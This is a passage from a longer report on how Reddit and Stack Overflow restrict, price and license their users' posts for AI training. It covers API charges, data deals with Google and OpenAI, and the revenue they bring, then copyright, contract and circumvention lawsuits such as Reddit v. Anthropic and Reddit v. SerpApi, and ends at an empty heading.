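Before 2023, a developer could download most of Reddit from Pushshift and all of Stack Overflow's questions and answers from its official data dump for free. Reddit and Stack Overflow have since restricted free access and begun selling access. The restrictions help sales because an AI company has little reason to pay for text it can copy for free.

### Reddit's API charges and the 2023 protest

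In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for heavy use of its API, which had been free. Steve Huffman, its co-founder and chief executive, presented this as a way to stop large AI companies from getting valuable data for free, but the first people affected were developers of apps for reading Reddit. The price was $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Apollo, a popular iPhone app, made about 7 billion requests a month, which would have cost its developer, Christian Selig, about $20 million a year. He closed the app on 30 June 2023, the day before the charges began, and several other developers also closed theirs.

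On 12 June, moderators of thousands of subreddits set them to private in protest, which hid their threads from the public. Most planned to close for two days, but some stayed closed longer. Reddit exempted some non-commercial apps for people with disabilities from the price but otherwise kept it. It also warned moderators that it could replace them if their communities stayed closed, and most reopened within weeks.

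The API price is a poor guide to what AI training data cost. One request can return up to 100 posts or comments, so fetching all 27 billion now on Reddit would cost about $65,000 at the listed price, roughly a thousandth of what Google reportedly pays each year. Rate limits would make such a download impractical, but the bigger obstacle is Reddit's API terms, which since 2023 have not allowed anyone to train a model on users' posts without further permission. An AI company that signs a licence is therefore paying mainly for permission, and for a complete and steady supply.

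### Pushshift, robots.txt and the Internet Archive

Reddit cut off Pushshift's access in May 2023, saying the archive had broken its API terms. It later let Pushshift serve approved moderators, who used it to look up past posts, but researchers and AI developers lost their usual source. The block did not affect copies people had already downloaded, and files covering roughly Reddit's first 17 years still circulate.

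Around 25 June 2024, Reddit then changed its robots.txt, the file that lists the pages a website asks crawlers to avoid. Willison (2024) quotes the new version, which asks every crawler to stay away from every page. Google's crawler appeared to get a different file, and Google soon became the only big search engine that could show new Reddit threads. Willison thought this was probably connected to Google's licence, but the connection was unconfirmed. Reddit denied it and said that some other search engines would not make enforceable promises about using its posts for AI.

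A robots.txt file can't stop a crawler whose operator ignores it. It mainly affects organisations that follow the rules, such as Common Crawl, whose archive supplies most open training corpora. Reddit also blocks suspicious traffic, but a determined scraper can spread its requests over many IP addresses. The 2024 change therefore restricted open research more than it restricted the companies Reddit most wanted to stop.

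In August 2025 Reddit limited the Internet Archive, a non-profit library, to saving only Reddit's homepage. The Archive keeps dated copies of web pages in its Wayback Machine, and Reddit said AI companies had been scraping its posts from there. The Wayback Machine could no longer save threads, comments or user profiles. Reddit also objected that the Archive kept posts that users had deleted. That is a real privacy concern, but the limit also stops historians and journalists from checking what a thread used to contain.

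### The login-first design

On 29 October 2026 Reddit announced that it would become a site mainly for logged-in users. Its plans are still unsettled, according to *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026). The company will test the design outside the United States before the end of the year, then introduce it gradually.

| Part of Reddit | Access without logging in |
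|---|---|
| Homepage | Stays open |
| A page reached from a search engine or shared link | Stays open |
| Other threads and subreddits | Not yet decided |
| Commenting and voting | Still requires an account |

Reuters' *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026) describes Reddit's plan to require sign-ins for most content. Users won't have to give their real names, and they will be able to browse the app in a read-only incognito mode, separate from their account's activity.

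The plan reverses Reddit's earlier position. In October 2023, after the Washington Post reported that Reddit might wall off its content from Google search, the company denied only the claim that users might have to log in, according to techyes (2023). Huffman told Fischer that he had resisted the change because he believed in an open internet.

Reddit says most unauthorised scraping happens on the part of the site open to visitors without an account. Scraping through an account is easier to control, because Reddit can ban the account or limit how many pages it loads. But threads reached through a search engine will stay open, so a scraper could collect links from search results and visit them one at a time. The protection will depend on how many of these pages Reddit lets an anonymous visitor read.

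Reddit's other motive is advertising. Logged-in users are about five times as engaged as other visitors, and they and the app bring in more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience. Visitors from search engines bring in much less, and Reddit told shareholders that search referrals fell by more than a million a week on average during October. If this continues, the number of daily users, now 130 million, could fall by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter.

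Reddit blames Google's AI features, which answer many questions on the results page. That is plausible, but probably not the whole explanation. On the July 2026 earnings call, Huffman also mentioned a decline in visits from search to machine-translated pages (Reddit, 2026). Nine months earlier, Reddit (2025) had called machine translation into 30 languages a major driver of its growth outside the United States. Google may have started to rank translated pages lower, though Huffman said that Reddit rarely gets much insight into such changes.

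Reddit had gained a great deal from Google before these losses. Columbia Journalism Review describes a change to Google's ranking that favoured Reddit and other forums, so part of the recent fall may be a return towards normal.

### What Google and OpenAI bought

Reddit disclosed the value of its first AI contracts in February 2024, when it filed to go public. The month before, it had signed data licences worth a total of $203.0 million, with terms of two to three years. The filing didn't name the buyers. Google announced its deal with Reddit on the day of the filing, and OpenAI announced one on 16 May.

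Neither company gave a price. According to mythos.one's *Reddit's Data Licensing Deals*, the commonly cited figure for Google, $60 million a year, comes from a Reuters report that relied on unnamed sources. Three years at that price would come to $180 million, leaving about $23 million of the disclosed total for other buyers.

The usual figure for OpenAI's payments, about $70 million a year, is less reliable because it is a trade publication's estimate from 2025. Reddit's annual filing suggests a lower figure. Reddit (2026) expected all its long-term contracts, mainly content licences, to bring in $118.9 million in 2026. If Google accounts for $60 million of that, at most $58.9 million is left for OpenAI and every other long-term buyer. The $70 million estimate could still be right if Google pays less than reported, if one of the contracts ends during 2026, or if part of OpenAI's payment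 varies with use and so falls outside the total.

The two companies said their deals covered more than training. Google said its deal would help it "display, train on, and otherwise use" Reddit's content, but would not change its use of pages open to crawlers. Both companies get live, structured access through Reddit's API. A new post arrives soon after the user writes it, with its place in the thread and other details in separate fields, so the buyer doesn't have to extract the text from a web page. According to Reddit's 2024 filing, licensees also receive a bulk transfer of data every quarter.

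OpenAI's deal was broader. OpenAI could bring Reddit posts into ChatGPT and other products, Reddit could build features on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI agreed to advertise on Reddit. Such an exchange is hard to value as a yearly fee, which may also explain some of the uncertainty about the price.

On the July 2026 call, Huffman listed four uses of Reddit data:

- training;
- post-training, which he described as teaching models how to talk;
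- grounding, meaning that a model bases an answer on posts it has just retrieved;
- serving as a search index.

The last two depend on a continuing supply of new posts, so a buyer that stops paying would lose them, though a model already trained on the archive would keep what it learned.

### What the licences earn

Reddit reports licence fees as part of "other revenue", which also includes direct sales to users, such as subscriptions. The first three rows below come from its annual filing. In the last row, advertising revenue is the sum of the quarterly figures in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026), and other revenue comes from mythos.one.

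| Period | Advertising | Other revenue | Other revenue's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $788.8 million | $15.2 million | 1.9% |
| 2024 | $1,185.5 million | $114.7 million | 8.8% |
| 2025 | $2,062.5 million | $140.0 million | 6.4% |
| January–September 2026 | $2,234 million | $130.0 million | 5.5% |

The jump in 2024 is almost certainly due to the AI contracts. Early that year, before the OpenAI deal, Reddit expected more than $66 million from them, according to The Information. Since then other revenue has kept growing, but advertising has grown much faster. In the third quarter of 2026, other revenue was $48 million of $895 million in total, about 5%.

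This understates what the licences contribute to profit, because selling another copy of its data costs Reddit little. If the $48 million had cost nothing to earn, it would have made up about 12% of the quarter's $402.3 million in adjusted earnings, which exclude interest, tax, depreciation and stock-based pay.

Google pays Reddit $60 million a year, or about 0.2 cents for each of the site's 27 billion posts and comments. A user with 5,000 comments would earn about $11 a year if Reddit passed on the whole fee, but Reddit doesn't share the money with its users.

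The average understates what a buyer pays for useful data, though. Dolma's filters kept less than about 6% of Reddit's posts and comments, and at that rate the price is closer to 4 cents for each usable one. A buyer that already had the archive and only wanted new posts and comments would pay about 1.5 cents each, since Reddit gains around a billion a quarter. The same $60 million would buy about 46 million human comparisons at the $1.30 price that Banerjee and colleagues used. Those would probably be better preference data than Reddit's votes, but they wouldn't give a chatbot information about recent events, such as last week's phone release.

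Companies also report how much revenue their existing long-term contracts will bring in later. For Reddit, this figure fell from $143.7 million at the end of 2025 to $62.4 million at the end of September 2026, according to mythos.one, mostly because Reddit earned the money during the year. The amount due in 2027 rose over the same nine months, from $24.8 million to $30.5 million, so Reddit must have signed or extended at least one contract. But $30.5 million is only about a quarter of what the long-term contracts were due to bring in during 2026. Unless Reddit renews its big licences or finds new buyers, most of this income will stop.

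Reddit appears to have smaller buyers too. Its long-term contracts were due to earn about $30 million a quarter in 2026, so around $18 million of the third quarter's other revenue came from elsewhere. In 2023, before the AI contracts, all other revenue was about $4 million a quarter. Subscriptions may have grown, but some of the difference is probably new or short-term licences. That would fit Huffman's remark in July that he saw "an expanding marketplace" with more buyers than Google and OpenAI.

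### The talks over the next contracts

By September 2025, Reddit was in early talks with Google about a new deal. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025) says that Reddit proposed a partnership that would encourage Google's users to contribute actively to Reddit's forums. Reddit was also exploring a fee that would rise as its posts became more important to AI answers, which reporters called dynamic pricing.

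A flat fee suits training, because the developer copies the archive once and neither side can easily measure how much it improved the model. Retrieval reads posts again for each answer, so a charge per use makes more sense. Even tiny charges could add up to large sums. Google's AI Overviews have about 2.5 billion monthly users, according to Newsroom America's *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (2026). If each user saw one summary a month based on Reddit, a fee of 0.2 cents per summary would come to $60 million a year, as much as Google reportedly pays Reddit now for all its access.

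Counting the posts Google uses is difficult because only Google knows which ones its system reads, and its citations don't include them all. Reddit would need the right to inspect Google's records, or a formula that both sides trusted.

On 22 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit had discussed cutting off Google's access to its posts for AI. The contract was nearing its end, and The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content* says that executives reportedly wanted to price the next one by usage. Reddit's shares fell by as much as 9% that day, according to International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026). The company said only that, like any business, it was doing "what's best for Reddit" in the negotiations (EMARKETER, *Reddit reportedly weighs ending Google content licensing deal*).

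On the call eight days later, Huffman was careful not to give an ultimatum. He described training, ordinary search links and AI Overviews as separate decisions, and said a wide range of outcomes was possible. Jen Wong, the chief operating officer, told Bloomberg that Reddit also wanted any deal to bring it new users. Executives want chatbots that draw answers from Reddit to credit the site and send people there.

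The reported $60 million is about 2% of Reddit's $3.09 billion in revenue over the previous four quarters, and trivial for Google. Search traffic matters much more to Reddit than this money, which limits how hard it can bargain. If Reddit blocked Google entirely, it would lose visitors it can't quickly replace, and if it blocked only training, Google would still have models that had already learned from the archive. Reddit's bargaining position is probably strongest over new posts, since Google can't get a billion of them a quarter from anywhere else.

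Reddit's shares fell 21% on 31 July, the day after it announced second-quarter results but no new licence. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026), a Bloomberg report, attributes the fall to disappointment over licensing. But an analyst on the earnings call said the shares were falling because investors thought Reddit had a user problem in the United States. Licences bring in about 5% of Reddit's revenue, so the analyst's explanation seems at least as good.

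On 30 October the shares fell a further 29%, their worst day since Reddit went public, according to Slashdot's *Google's AI Overviews Lowered Reddit's Traffic. Its Stock Dropped 29%* (2026). The fall followed the warning about daily users, the login announcement and a weak sales forecast, so investors were probably worried mainly about the audience for advertising. In its latest quarterly filing, Reddit still lists whether to renew its licences as an open question, and it has not announced a renewal with Google or OpenAI.

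### Stack Overflow's deals and the users who deleted answers

Charging for access was harder for Stack Overflow, because it had spent years giving its data away under a licence that allows commercial reuse. In April 2023 it said it would charge AI developers. That June, users noticed that a scheduled data dump had not appeared, and the company admitted it had stopped publishing the dumps while it looked for a way to keep AI companies from using them for free. It resumed publishing them after users objected.

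Stack Overflow launched its paid product, OverflowAPI, in February 2024, with Google as the first announced customer. Google used it to bring Stack Overflow answers into the Gemini assistant for its cloud customers. OpenAI signed up in May 2024 and said it would credit Stack Overflow in ChatGPT and use the data to improve its models. In return, Stack Overflow would build features on OpenAI's technology. None of the companies published a price.

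Some users responded to Stack Overflow's deal with OpenAI by trying to delete their best answers. The site doesn't let authors delete accepted answers, so a few replaced the text with a protest message. Moderators restored the originals and suspended some of the accounts for a week. The protesters had written for other programmers without pay, and many felt that the company was selling their work. Stack Overflow held that contributors grant a permanent licence when they post and that deletion harms everyone who might need the answer. Both points are reasonable, but the episode probably did nothing to encourage people to write new answers, which the company needs most.

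In July 2024 Stack Overflow moved the dumps from the Internet Archive to its own site. Users must now log in, request the file and confirm that they won't use it to train a large language model. If they pass it on for that purpose, the company may refuse them later dumps. It is doubtful whether a site can add such a condition to text licensed under CC BY-SA, as the next section discusses. Volunteers have kept posting copies elsewhere, and anyone can still get the older dumps that the Pile and LLaMA used.

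By 2025 Stack Overflow was describing itself largely as a supplier of data. Prashanth Chandrasekar, its chief executive, compared its licences to Reddit's and said that AI laboratories paid for them in lump sums. In November 2025 it relaunched its private question-and-answer product for businesses as Stack Internal. A customer's staff write and check answers there, and the customer's AI tools can look them up along with each answer's author, date and apparent reliability. Press reports put Stack Overflow's total annual revenue at around $115 million, but there is no public figure for how much of it comes from AI licences.

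Stack Overflow extended this strategy in 2026 by launching a test site where AI agents post solutions. It needs new material because its main site now gets so few new questions, so its licences mostly cover an archive that buyers could already find in old data dumps. Buyers are paying for permission, a convenient format and legal protection, which are worth less each year as the answers age.

### Prices for sites without a sales team

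Google and OpenAI are unlikely to negotiate with the owners of small forums. Two projects from 2025 aim to let such sites set terms automatically.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard that a group of publishers and technology companies launched in September 2025, with support from Reddit, Quora, Yahoo and Medium. A site adds a line to its robots.txt file that points to a second file with its terms. In that file, the site can allow free use, ask for credit, or set a fee per crawl or per inference. A fee per inference is due each time a model uses the content to produce an answer, much like the usage-based pricing that Reddit wanted from Google. Sites can also join a collective that negotiates for them, as music-rights societies do for songwriters.

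RSL is voluntary, like robots.txt, so an AI company has to choose to read the terms and pay. No large AI developer had agreed to do so when the standard launched. Some network companies can block crawlers that lack a licence, which would make the terms harder to ignore.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, introduced Pay Per Crawl in July 2025 to enforce payment for crawling. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare can reply with a price and a rarely used web code meaning "payment required". The crawler gets the page only if it agrees to pay. Stack Overflow supported the project. Charging per crawl works well for new pages, but it earns nothing from archives that AI companies have already copied. The charge is also the same whether a system uses the page once or in a million answers.

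### A forum owner that trains its own models

A company that owns a forum can also profit from it by training its own models on the data. Naver, South Korea's largest search company, has run the question-and-answer site Knowledge iN since 2002 and also hosts Naver Cafe, a large network of community boards. It used text from both to train HyperCLOVA, a Korean language model it built in 2021. Its researchers reported that 27.3 billion of the 561.8 billion tokens came from Knowledge iN and 83.3 billion from Cafe. The two sources made up about a fifth of the text, a much larger share than forums do in most English corpora with published figures.

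Naver didn't have to negotiate a price for this text with an outside forum owner, and it also runs the search engine that sends readers to the forums. Reddit and Google are arguing over how to divide the benefits of posts, summaries and visitors, but Naver keeps all of those benefits. The people who wrote the posts are in much the same position in both countries, because the companies didn't base their use of the text on paying them.

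## Legal disputes over using forum posts

Reddit and Stack Overflow sell access to their users' posts, but the users keep the copyright and the companies have only a licence. This limits the lawsuits the companies can bring against AI developers, and it explains why the best-known case about training on Reddit posts includes no copyright claim.

### Who owns a post

Reddit users keep whatever ownership rights they have in their posts but give Reddit a worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable and sublicensable licence, according to Rijo's *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (2026). Because the licence is sublicensable, Reddit can sell Google access to their posts without asking them. Users also can't withdraw the licence by closing their accounts, since it is irrevocable.

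Reddit's license to its users' posts is non-exclusive, which hurts it in court. Users can give the same permission to anyone else, and under US law only the owner of an exclusive right can sue for copying. PPC Land's *SerpApi pushes to kill Reddit's DMCA suit over Google scraping* explains that one of Reddit's opponents now relies on a 2018 federal appeals court ruling that applied this rule to a licensee. Reddit owns the tens of thousands of posts and comments that it wrote itself, but the site has 27 billion.

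For about three weeks in the summer of 2012, the terms of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, gave it an exclusive licence to users' advertisements. A judge later let it sue a scraper for copying advertisements from those weeks, but not from other periods. Craigslist dropped the exclusive terms after critics objected, and a forum that tried the same today would probably face similar objections.

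Stack Exchange authors keep their copyright too, but they license their posts to everyone under CC BY-SA. Version 2.5 covers posts from before April 2011, version 3.0 covers posts from then until May 2018, and version 4.0 covers posts since. The site's terms give the company a separate, perpetual licence to use posts commercially.

A company that can't sue for copying has three main alternatives:

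- **Breach of contract.** The site argues that the scraper accepted its terms by using it and then broke them.
- **Trespass to chattels.** This old claim covers interference with someone's physical property, in this case servers. In California, the owner has to show that the interference harmed or impaired the property.
- **Circumvention.** Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act bans breaking through technical barriers that protect copyrighted works, and the person who sues need not own the copyright.

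Contract claims have often succeeded against scrapers. In 2022 an appeals court found that hiQ, a data company, probably hadn't broken the federal anti-hacking law by scraping public LinkedIn profiles, but the trial judge later ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. However, a contract binds only people who have agreed to it, and a developer who finds Reddit posts in Common Crawl or an old Pushshift file may never have agreed to Reddit's terms.

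In January 2024 a California judge ruled that Meta's terms of service didn't prohibit Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data, from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in. Reddit's move towards requiring users to log in could therefore help it in court, because it is much easier to show that someone with an account accepted the terms.

### Reddit v. Anthropic

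Reddit sued Anthropic in a San Francisco state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had copied Reddit posts to train Claude and had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. The complaint cites the 2021 Anthropic paper on preference models discussed earlier, which included a hand-picked list of subreddits. Anthropic disputes the claims.

There are five, all under California law: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels, interference with Reddit's contracts with its users, and unfair competition. In July 2025 Anthropic moved the case to federal court. A defendant can do this only if the case raises a federal question, so Anthropic argued that these were really copyright claims, which belong in federal court. Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces, or "preempts", a state claim if

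1. the work is of a kind that copyright covers, and
2. the right the plaintiff asserts is equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to make copies.

A claim survives if it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson found that Reddit's content probably met the first condition but that none of the five claims met the second (Rijo, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, 2026). The contract claim concerned how and why Anthropic used the site. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), the extra element was getting around technical safeguards in the unjust enrichment and trespass claims, and Reddit's privacy obligations to its users in the interference claim. Thompson also listed false statements by Anthropic,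 which fit the unfair competition claim best.

Thompson returned the case to state court without deciding who should win. Some statements in her order, including one that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, read like findings, but she was relying on the allegations in Reddit's complaint, which Anthropic hadn't yet had to answer. By law, she also had to send the case back if she had any doubt about federal jurisdiction.

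Fair use, the defence that has helped AI companies in copyright cases, does not apply to Reddit's contract claim against Anthropic. Reddit still has to prove harm, though. At its listed API price, 100,000 requests would cost $24, so the burden on its servers was probably slight. Reddit would have a stronger argument that Anthropic avoided a licence fee, and a court could use Reddit's deals with Google and OpenAI as a comparison.

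Anthropic has since repeated the preemption argument in state court, in a request to dismiss the case. *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (Miller, 2026) reports that the judge questioned the lawyers closely at a hearing on 12 August. He seemed receptive to Reddit's argument about user privacy but gave no sign of how he would rule. That hearing is the latest reported step in the case.

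### Why X lost a similar case

X Corp., the owner of the social network formerly called Twitter, had brought much the same claims against Bright Data in the federal court where Thompson sits. Judge William Alsup dismissed them in May 2024. X's users, like Reddit's, own their posts and grant the company only a non-exclusive licence. Alsup reasoned that if X could use its terms to decide who may copy those posts, it would be running a private copyright system, able to charge for text it didn't own and block uses that copyright law allows. He also found that X hadn't adequately alleged that the scraping harmed its servers.

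The two rulings can be reconciled because the judges applied different tests. Thompson asked whether each claim contained something beyond copying, while Alsup asked whether X's claims would frustrate the purpose of copyright law. A claim can pass Thompson's test and still fail Alsup's. Reddit also relies on its promises to users, such as its promise to respect deletion, which have little to do with who may copy a text.

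The California state judge doesn't have to follow either of them. If he takes Alsup's approach, the contract claim looks most at risk, because a term that allows copying for search but not for AI training closely resembles a copyright licence. The claim about interference with users' privacy should be the safest.

### Scraping Reddit through Google

Reddit filed its second case in October 2025, in New York, against Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, and three companies that supply scraped data or the means to collect it: SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit (2025) mainly alleges that they took its posts from Google's results pages rather than from Reddit itself. It says the three suppliers collected almost three billion of these pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025.

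Reddit says it set a trap for Perplexity by publishing a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity's answers included the post's contents within hours.

The barrier in this case is Google's SearchGuard, introduced in January 2025, which gives browsers small tests to tell people from automated software. Reddit argues that getting past it violates section 1201, which Congress added to copyright law through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, originally with protections such as DVD copy protection in mind. A plaintiff can ask for $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. At $200 a page, three billion pages come to $600 billion. No court is likely to award that, but the threat of such a sum gives a plaintiff with a plausible claim a great deal of leverage.

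On 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer ruled on requests by SerpApi and Perplexity to dismiss the case. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they could support a valid claim. The results below come from Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026).

| Reddit's claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evading an access control, section 1201(a)(1)(A) | Continues against SerpApi and Perplexity | SearchGuard plausibly controls access, and both plausibly got past it |
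| Supplying tools to evade access controls, section 1201(a)(2) | Continues against SerpApi | SerpApi didn't dispute that its tool was designed or marketed for this |
| Supplying tools to evade copying controls, section 1201(b) | Dismissed | SearchGuard limits who reaches a page, not what they do with it |
| Unfair competition and unjust enrichment | Dismissed | Equivalent to copyright claims |
| Civil conspiracy | Continues | An agreement to evade a barrier goes beyond copying |

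SerpApi had argued that only copyright owners can sue under section 1201. Engelmayer disagreed, because the statute lets "any person injured" sue. He accepted that the scraping could have injured Reddit by putting Reddit's own posts at risk, removing Perplexity's reason to buy a licence, and undermining its promise that users can delete what they write. He noted that people discuss addiction, trauma and fertility on Reddit partly because they can remove their posts later.

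The harder question was whether SearchGuard controls access at all, given that anyone with a browser can read the same page. Engelmayer compared it to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents. He also rejected the argument that search snippets are too short for copyright, because the rule excluding short texts covers names and slogans, not passages of several sentences.

Perplexity had described the case as a "daisy chain" and said that merely buying scraped data couldn't break section 1201, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). But Reddit alleged that Perplexity set up and ran the searches itself, and Engelmayer considered that allegation enough. A developer who bought a finished dataset from a scraper would have a better defence.

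Google had less success with a similar suit against SerpApi. In July 2026 a California judge dismissed it, with permission to try again, because Google hadn't described its licences with the content's owners. Reddit had described its agreement with Google in detail, including the duty to protect the posts from unauthorised access. A data licence can therefore give forum owners useful evidence as well as income. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* also makes this point. Google filed a narrower version of its suit, and SerpApi asked the judge to dismiss that one too.

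SerpApi answered Reddit on 28 August with antitrust counterclaims based on the 2024 change to Reddit's robots.txt, which shut out Bing, DuckDuckGo and other search engines but apparently not Google. At the time, the consultancy Merj fetched the file through one of Google's testing tools and got a version that allowed indexing. The facts look solid, but the counterclaims may still fail because US antitrust law seldom forces a company to deal with its customers' rivals. The case continues, and Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit* describes a dispute over Perplexity's lawyers in November 2026.

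### The objection from the open web

Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, argues in *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) that Reddit is using a copyright statute to control text it doesn't own, on pages that belong to Google. He thinks a Reddit win would "break how search engines, archives, and the web itself operate", since all of them depend on software that reads public pages.

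Masnick is right that the theory reaches far beyond AI. New York courts have not accepted fair use as a defence to circumvention, so a researcher or archive could break section 1201 by bypassing a bot test, even where copying the page would be legal. Under Reddit's reading, the operator of a barrier and its business partners could decide which companies may use machines to read public writing. Masnick returned to the point when Google's own suit failed, noting that Google had built its business on scraping the web.

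His claim that most of the open internet would close is harder to support. Engelmayer's ruling applies only to pages behind a technical barrier, and Reddit's lawyer conceded in court that the company had no section 1201 claim for 2024, before SearchGuard existed. Reddit's robots.txt already disallowed almost every crawler in the second half of that year, so even Reddit doesn't argue that ignoring such a file is circumvention. The ruling's effect could still grow, because more websites now use bot tests.

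The ruling also leaves the central facts undecided. Reddit still has to prove that the defendants got past SearchGuard, and SerpApi can appeal if it loses. Courts disagree on whether circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement, but Engelmayer didn't have to settle the question because he found a connection.

### Fair use and what it means for forum text

A developer sued by an author for copying posts can claim fair use, which allows some copying without permission. US judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was taken and the effect on the market for the original. Four rulings on AI training matter most so far.

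| Ruling | Copied text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross, trial court, February 2025 | Summaries of legal points | Not fair use |
| Bartz v. Anthropic, trial court, June 2025 | Books | Training was fair use, but keeping pirated copies was not |
| Kadrey v. Meta, trial court, June 2025 | Books | Fair use, on the evidence the authors presented |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross, appeals court, September 2026 | Summaries of legal points | Not fair use |

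In the Bartz case, Judge Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use because its purpose was so different from that of the books. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of pirated books, and he sent the claims over those copies to trial. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*.

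Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided for Meta but said he thought training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many cases. He worried that a model could flood the market with competing books, and said the authors had lost because they hadn't produced evidence of this.

Ross, a start-up, trained its legal search tool on memos of legal questions with good and bad answers. Contractors had written the memos using headnotes, the short summaries in Thomson Reuters' database Westlaw. The Third Circuit's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were creative enough for copyright, and Ross wanted to use them for a very similar purpose, in direct competition with Westlaw. The ruling was the first by a US appeals court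 on AI training and fair use, although the judges stressed that it didn't concern generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

The Third Circuit's ruling helps people who write forum posts. Westlaw's editors summarise court opinions that anyone may copy, aiming for 800 characters or fewer. If such summaries qualify for copyright, so does an ordinary explanatory paragraph on Stack Overflow. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The doctrine is especially relevant to code. In the earlier Python example, hardly anyone could claim copyright in the one-line dictionary solution, because there are few sensible ways to write it, but the long paragraph explaining it would be protected.

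The emphasis on competition could also favour forum authors. A chatbot that answers programming questions does much the same job as Stack Overflow, and the fall in posts that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured is the kind of evidence that Chhabria found missing. But the harm falls mostly on Stack Overflow, which doesn't own the answers. The people who wrote them were never paid and have little income to lose. They could claim a lost chance to license their posts for AI training, but Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count that kind of loss.

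Registration is the bigger obstacle for authors. An American author has to register a work with the US Copyright Office before suing, and can usually get the large fixed damages only if she registered before the copying began. The Bartz settlement covered only registered books. The office accepts up to 50 short online texts in one application, for about $65. A Reddit user with 5,000 eligible comments would need at least 100 applications, costing about $6,500, while her share of Google's reported fee would be about $11 a year. Individual forum users are therefore unlikely to bring many of these cases, even if judges reject the fair use defense.

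Other courts may not follow the Third Circuit. In April 2026 the same court had leaned towards fair use for UpCodes, a website that republishes building standards that are part of the law, because it served a different purpose and the standards' owner hadn't shown lost sales, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. In California, where music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, the judge called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" at a hearing on 30 October, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

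### Crediting authors of Stack Exchange answers

No court seems to have decided whether a developer who trains on Stack Exchange answers must comply with CC BY-SA, which requires crediting the author and licensing any adaptation on the same terms.

Chandrasekar, Stack Overflow's chief executive, argued in 2023 that developers were breaking the licence, because a company selling a model can't credit every person whose answers went into it. The argument for this view is that training requires copying whole answers, which the licence permits only if developers meet its conditions. Contributors also gave their work away in return for credit, and crediting them costs little compared with paying them.

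The opposing argument is that the licence applies only where someone needs the copyright owner's permission. If training is fair use, or falls under one of the European exceptions described below, the developer doesn't need the licence and isn't bound by its conditions. Creative Commons, which wrote the licences, interprets them the same way. Under Alsup's reasoning in the Bartz case, a developer could probably train on the official Stack Exchange dump without crediting anyone. This would be less certain under the Third Circuit's reasoning, particularly for a chatbot that competes with the site.

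The share-alike condition would also require a developer to license the model itself under CC BY-SA if the model counted as an adaptation of the answers. European courts have split on the related question of whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 a UK judge ruled that an image model wasn't an infringing copy of its training pictures, because it didn't store them. A week later a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because they could reproduce the lyrics from memory. Under the Munich court's approach, the condition might apply to answers a model has memorised, but a model probably hasn't memorised an ordinary answer that appeared only once or twice in training.

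In 2022 several programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over similar conditions, because Copilot, a coding assistant, had trained on public code whose licences required credit. The judge dismissed their claim that the companies had unlawfully removed authorship information, since Copilot's output wasn't identical to their code, and the programmers appealed. He let them pursue their claim that the companies had broken the licences, which is the closest existing test of Chandrasekar's argument.

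Anyone who publishes a dataset containing Stack Overflow answers is distributing copies and should credit the authors, for instance by keeping a link to each original. A chatbot that looks up an answer and repeats it can easily show the author and a link, and OpenAI has agreed to credit Stack Overflow in ChatGPT. It is less clear how to handle models that learned from an answer but no longer have any record of it.

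CC BY-SA also limits what Stack Overflow can do. People who download its data dump now have to promise not to use it to train a language model. But anyone who shares text under the licence is forbidden from adding restrictions, and every recipient gets the same rights directly from the users who wrote it. Stack Overflow could reply that it relies on its separate licence from users, and that the promise is a contract between it and the person downloading. It might then be able to sue that person for breaking the promise, but it couldn't stop others from training on the same answers if they got them from an older dump or a volunteer's copy.

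### Deleted posts and privacy

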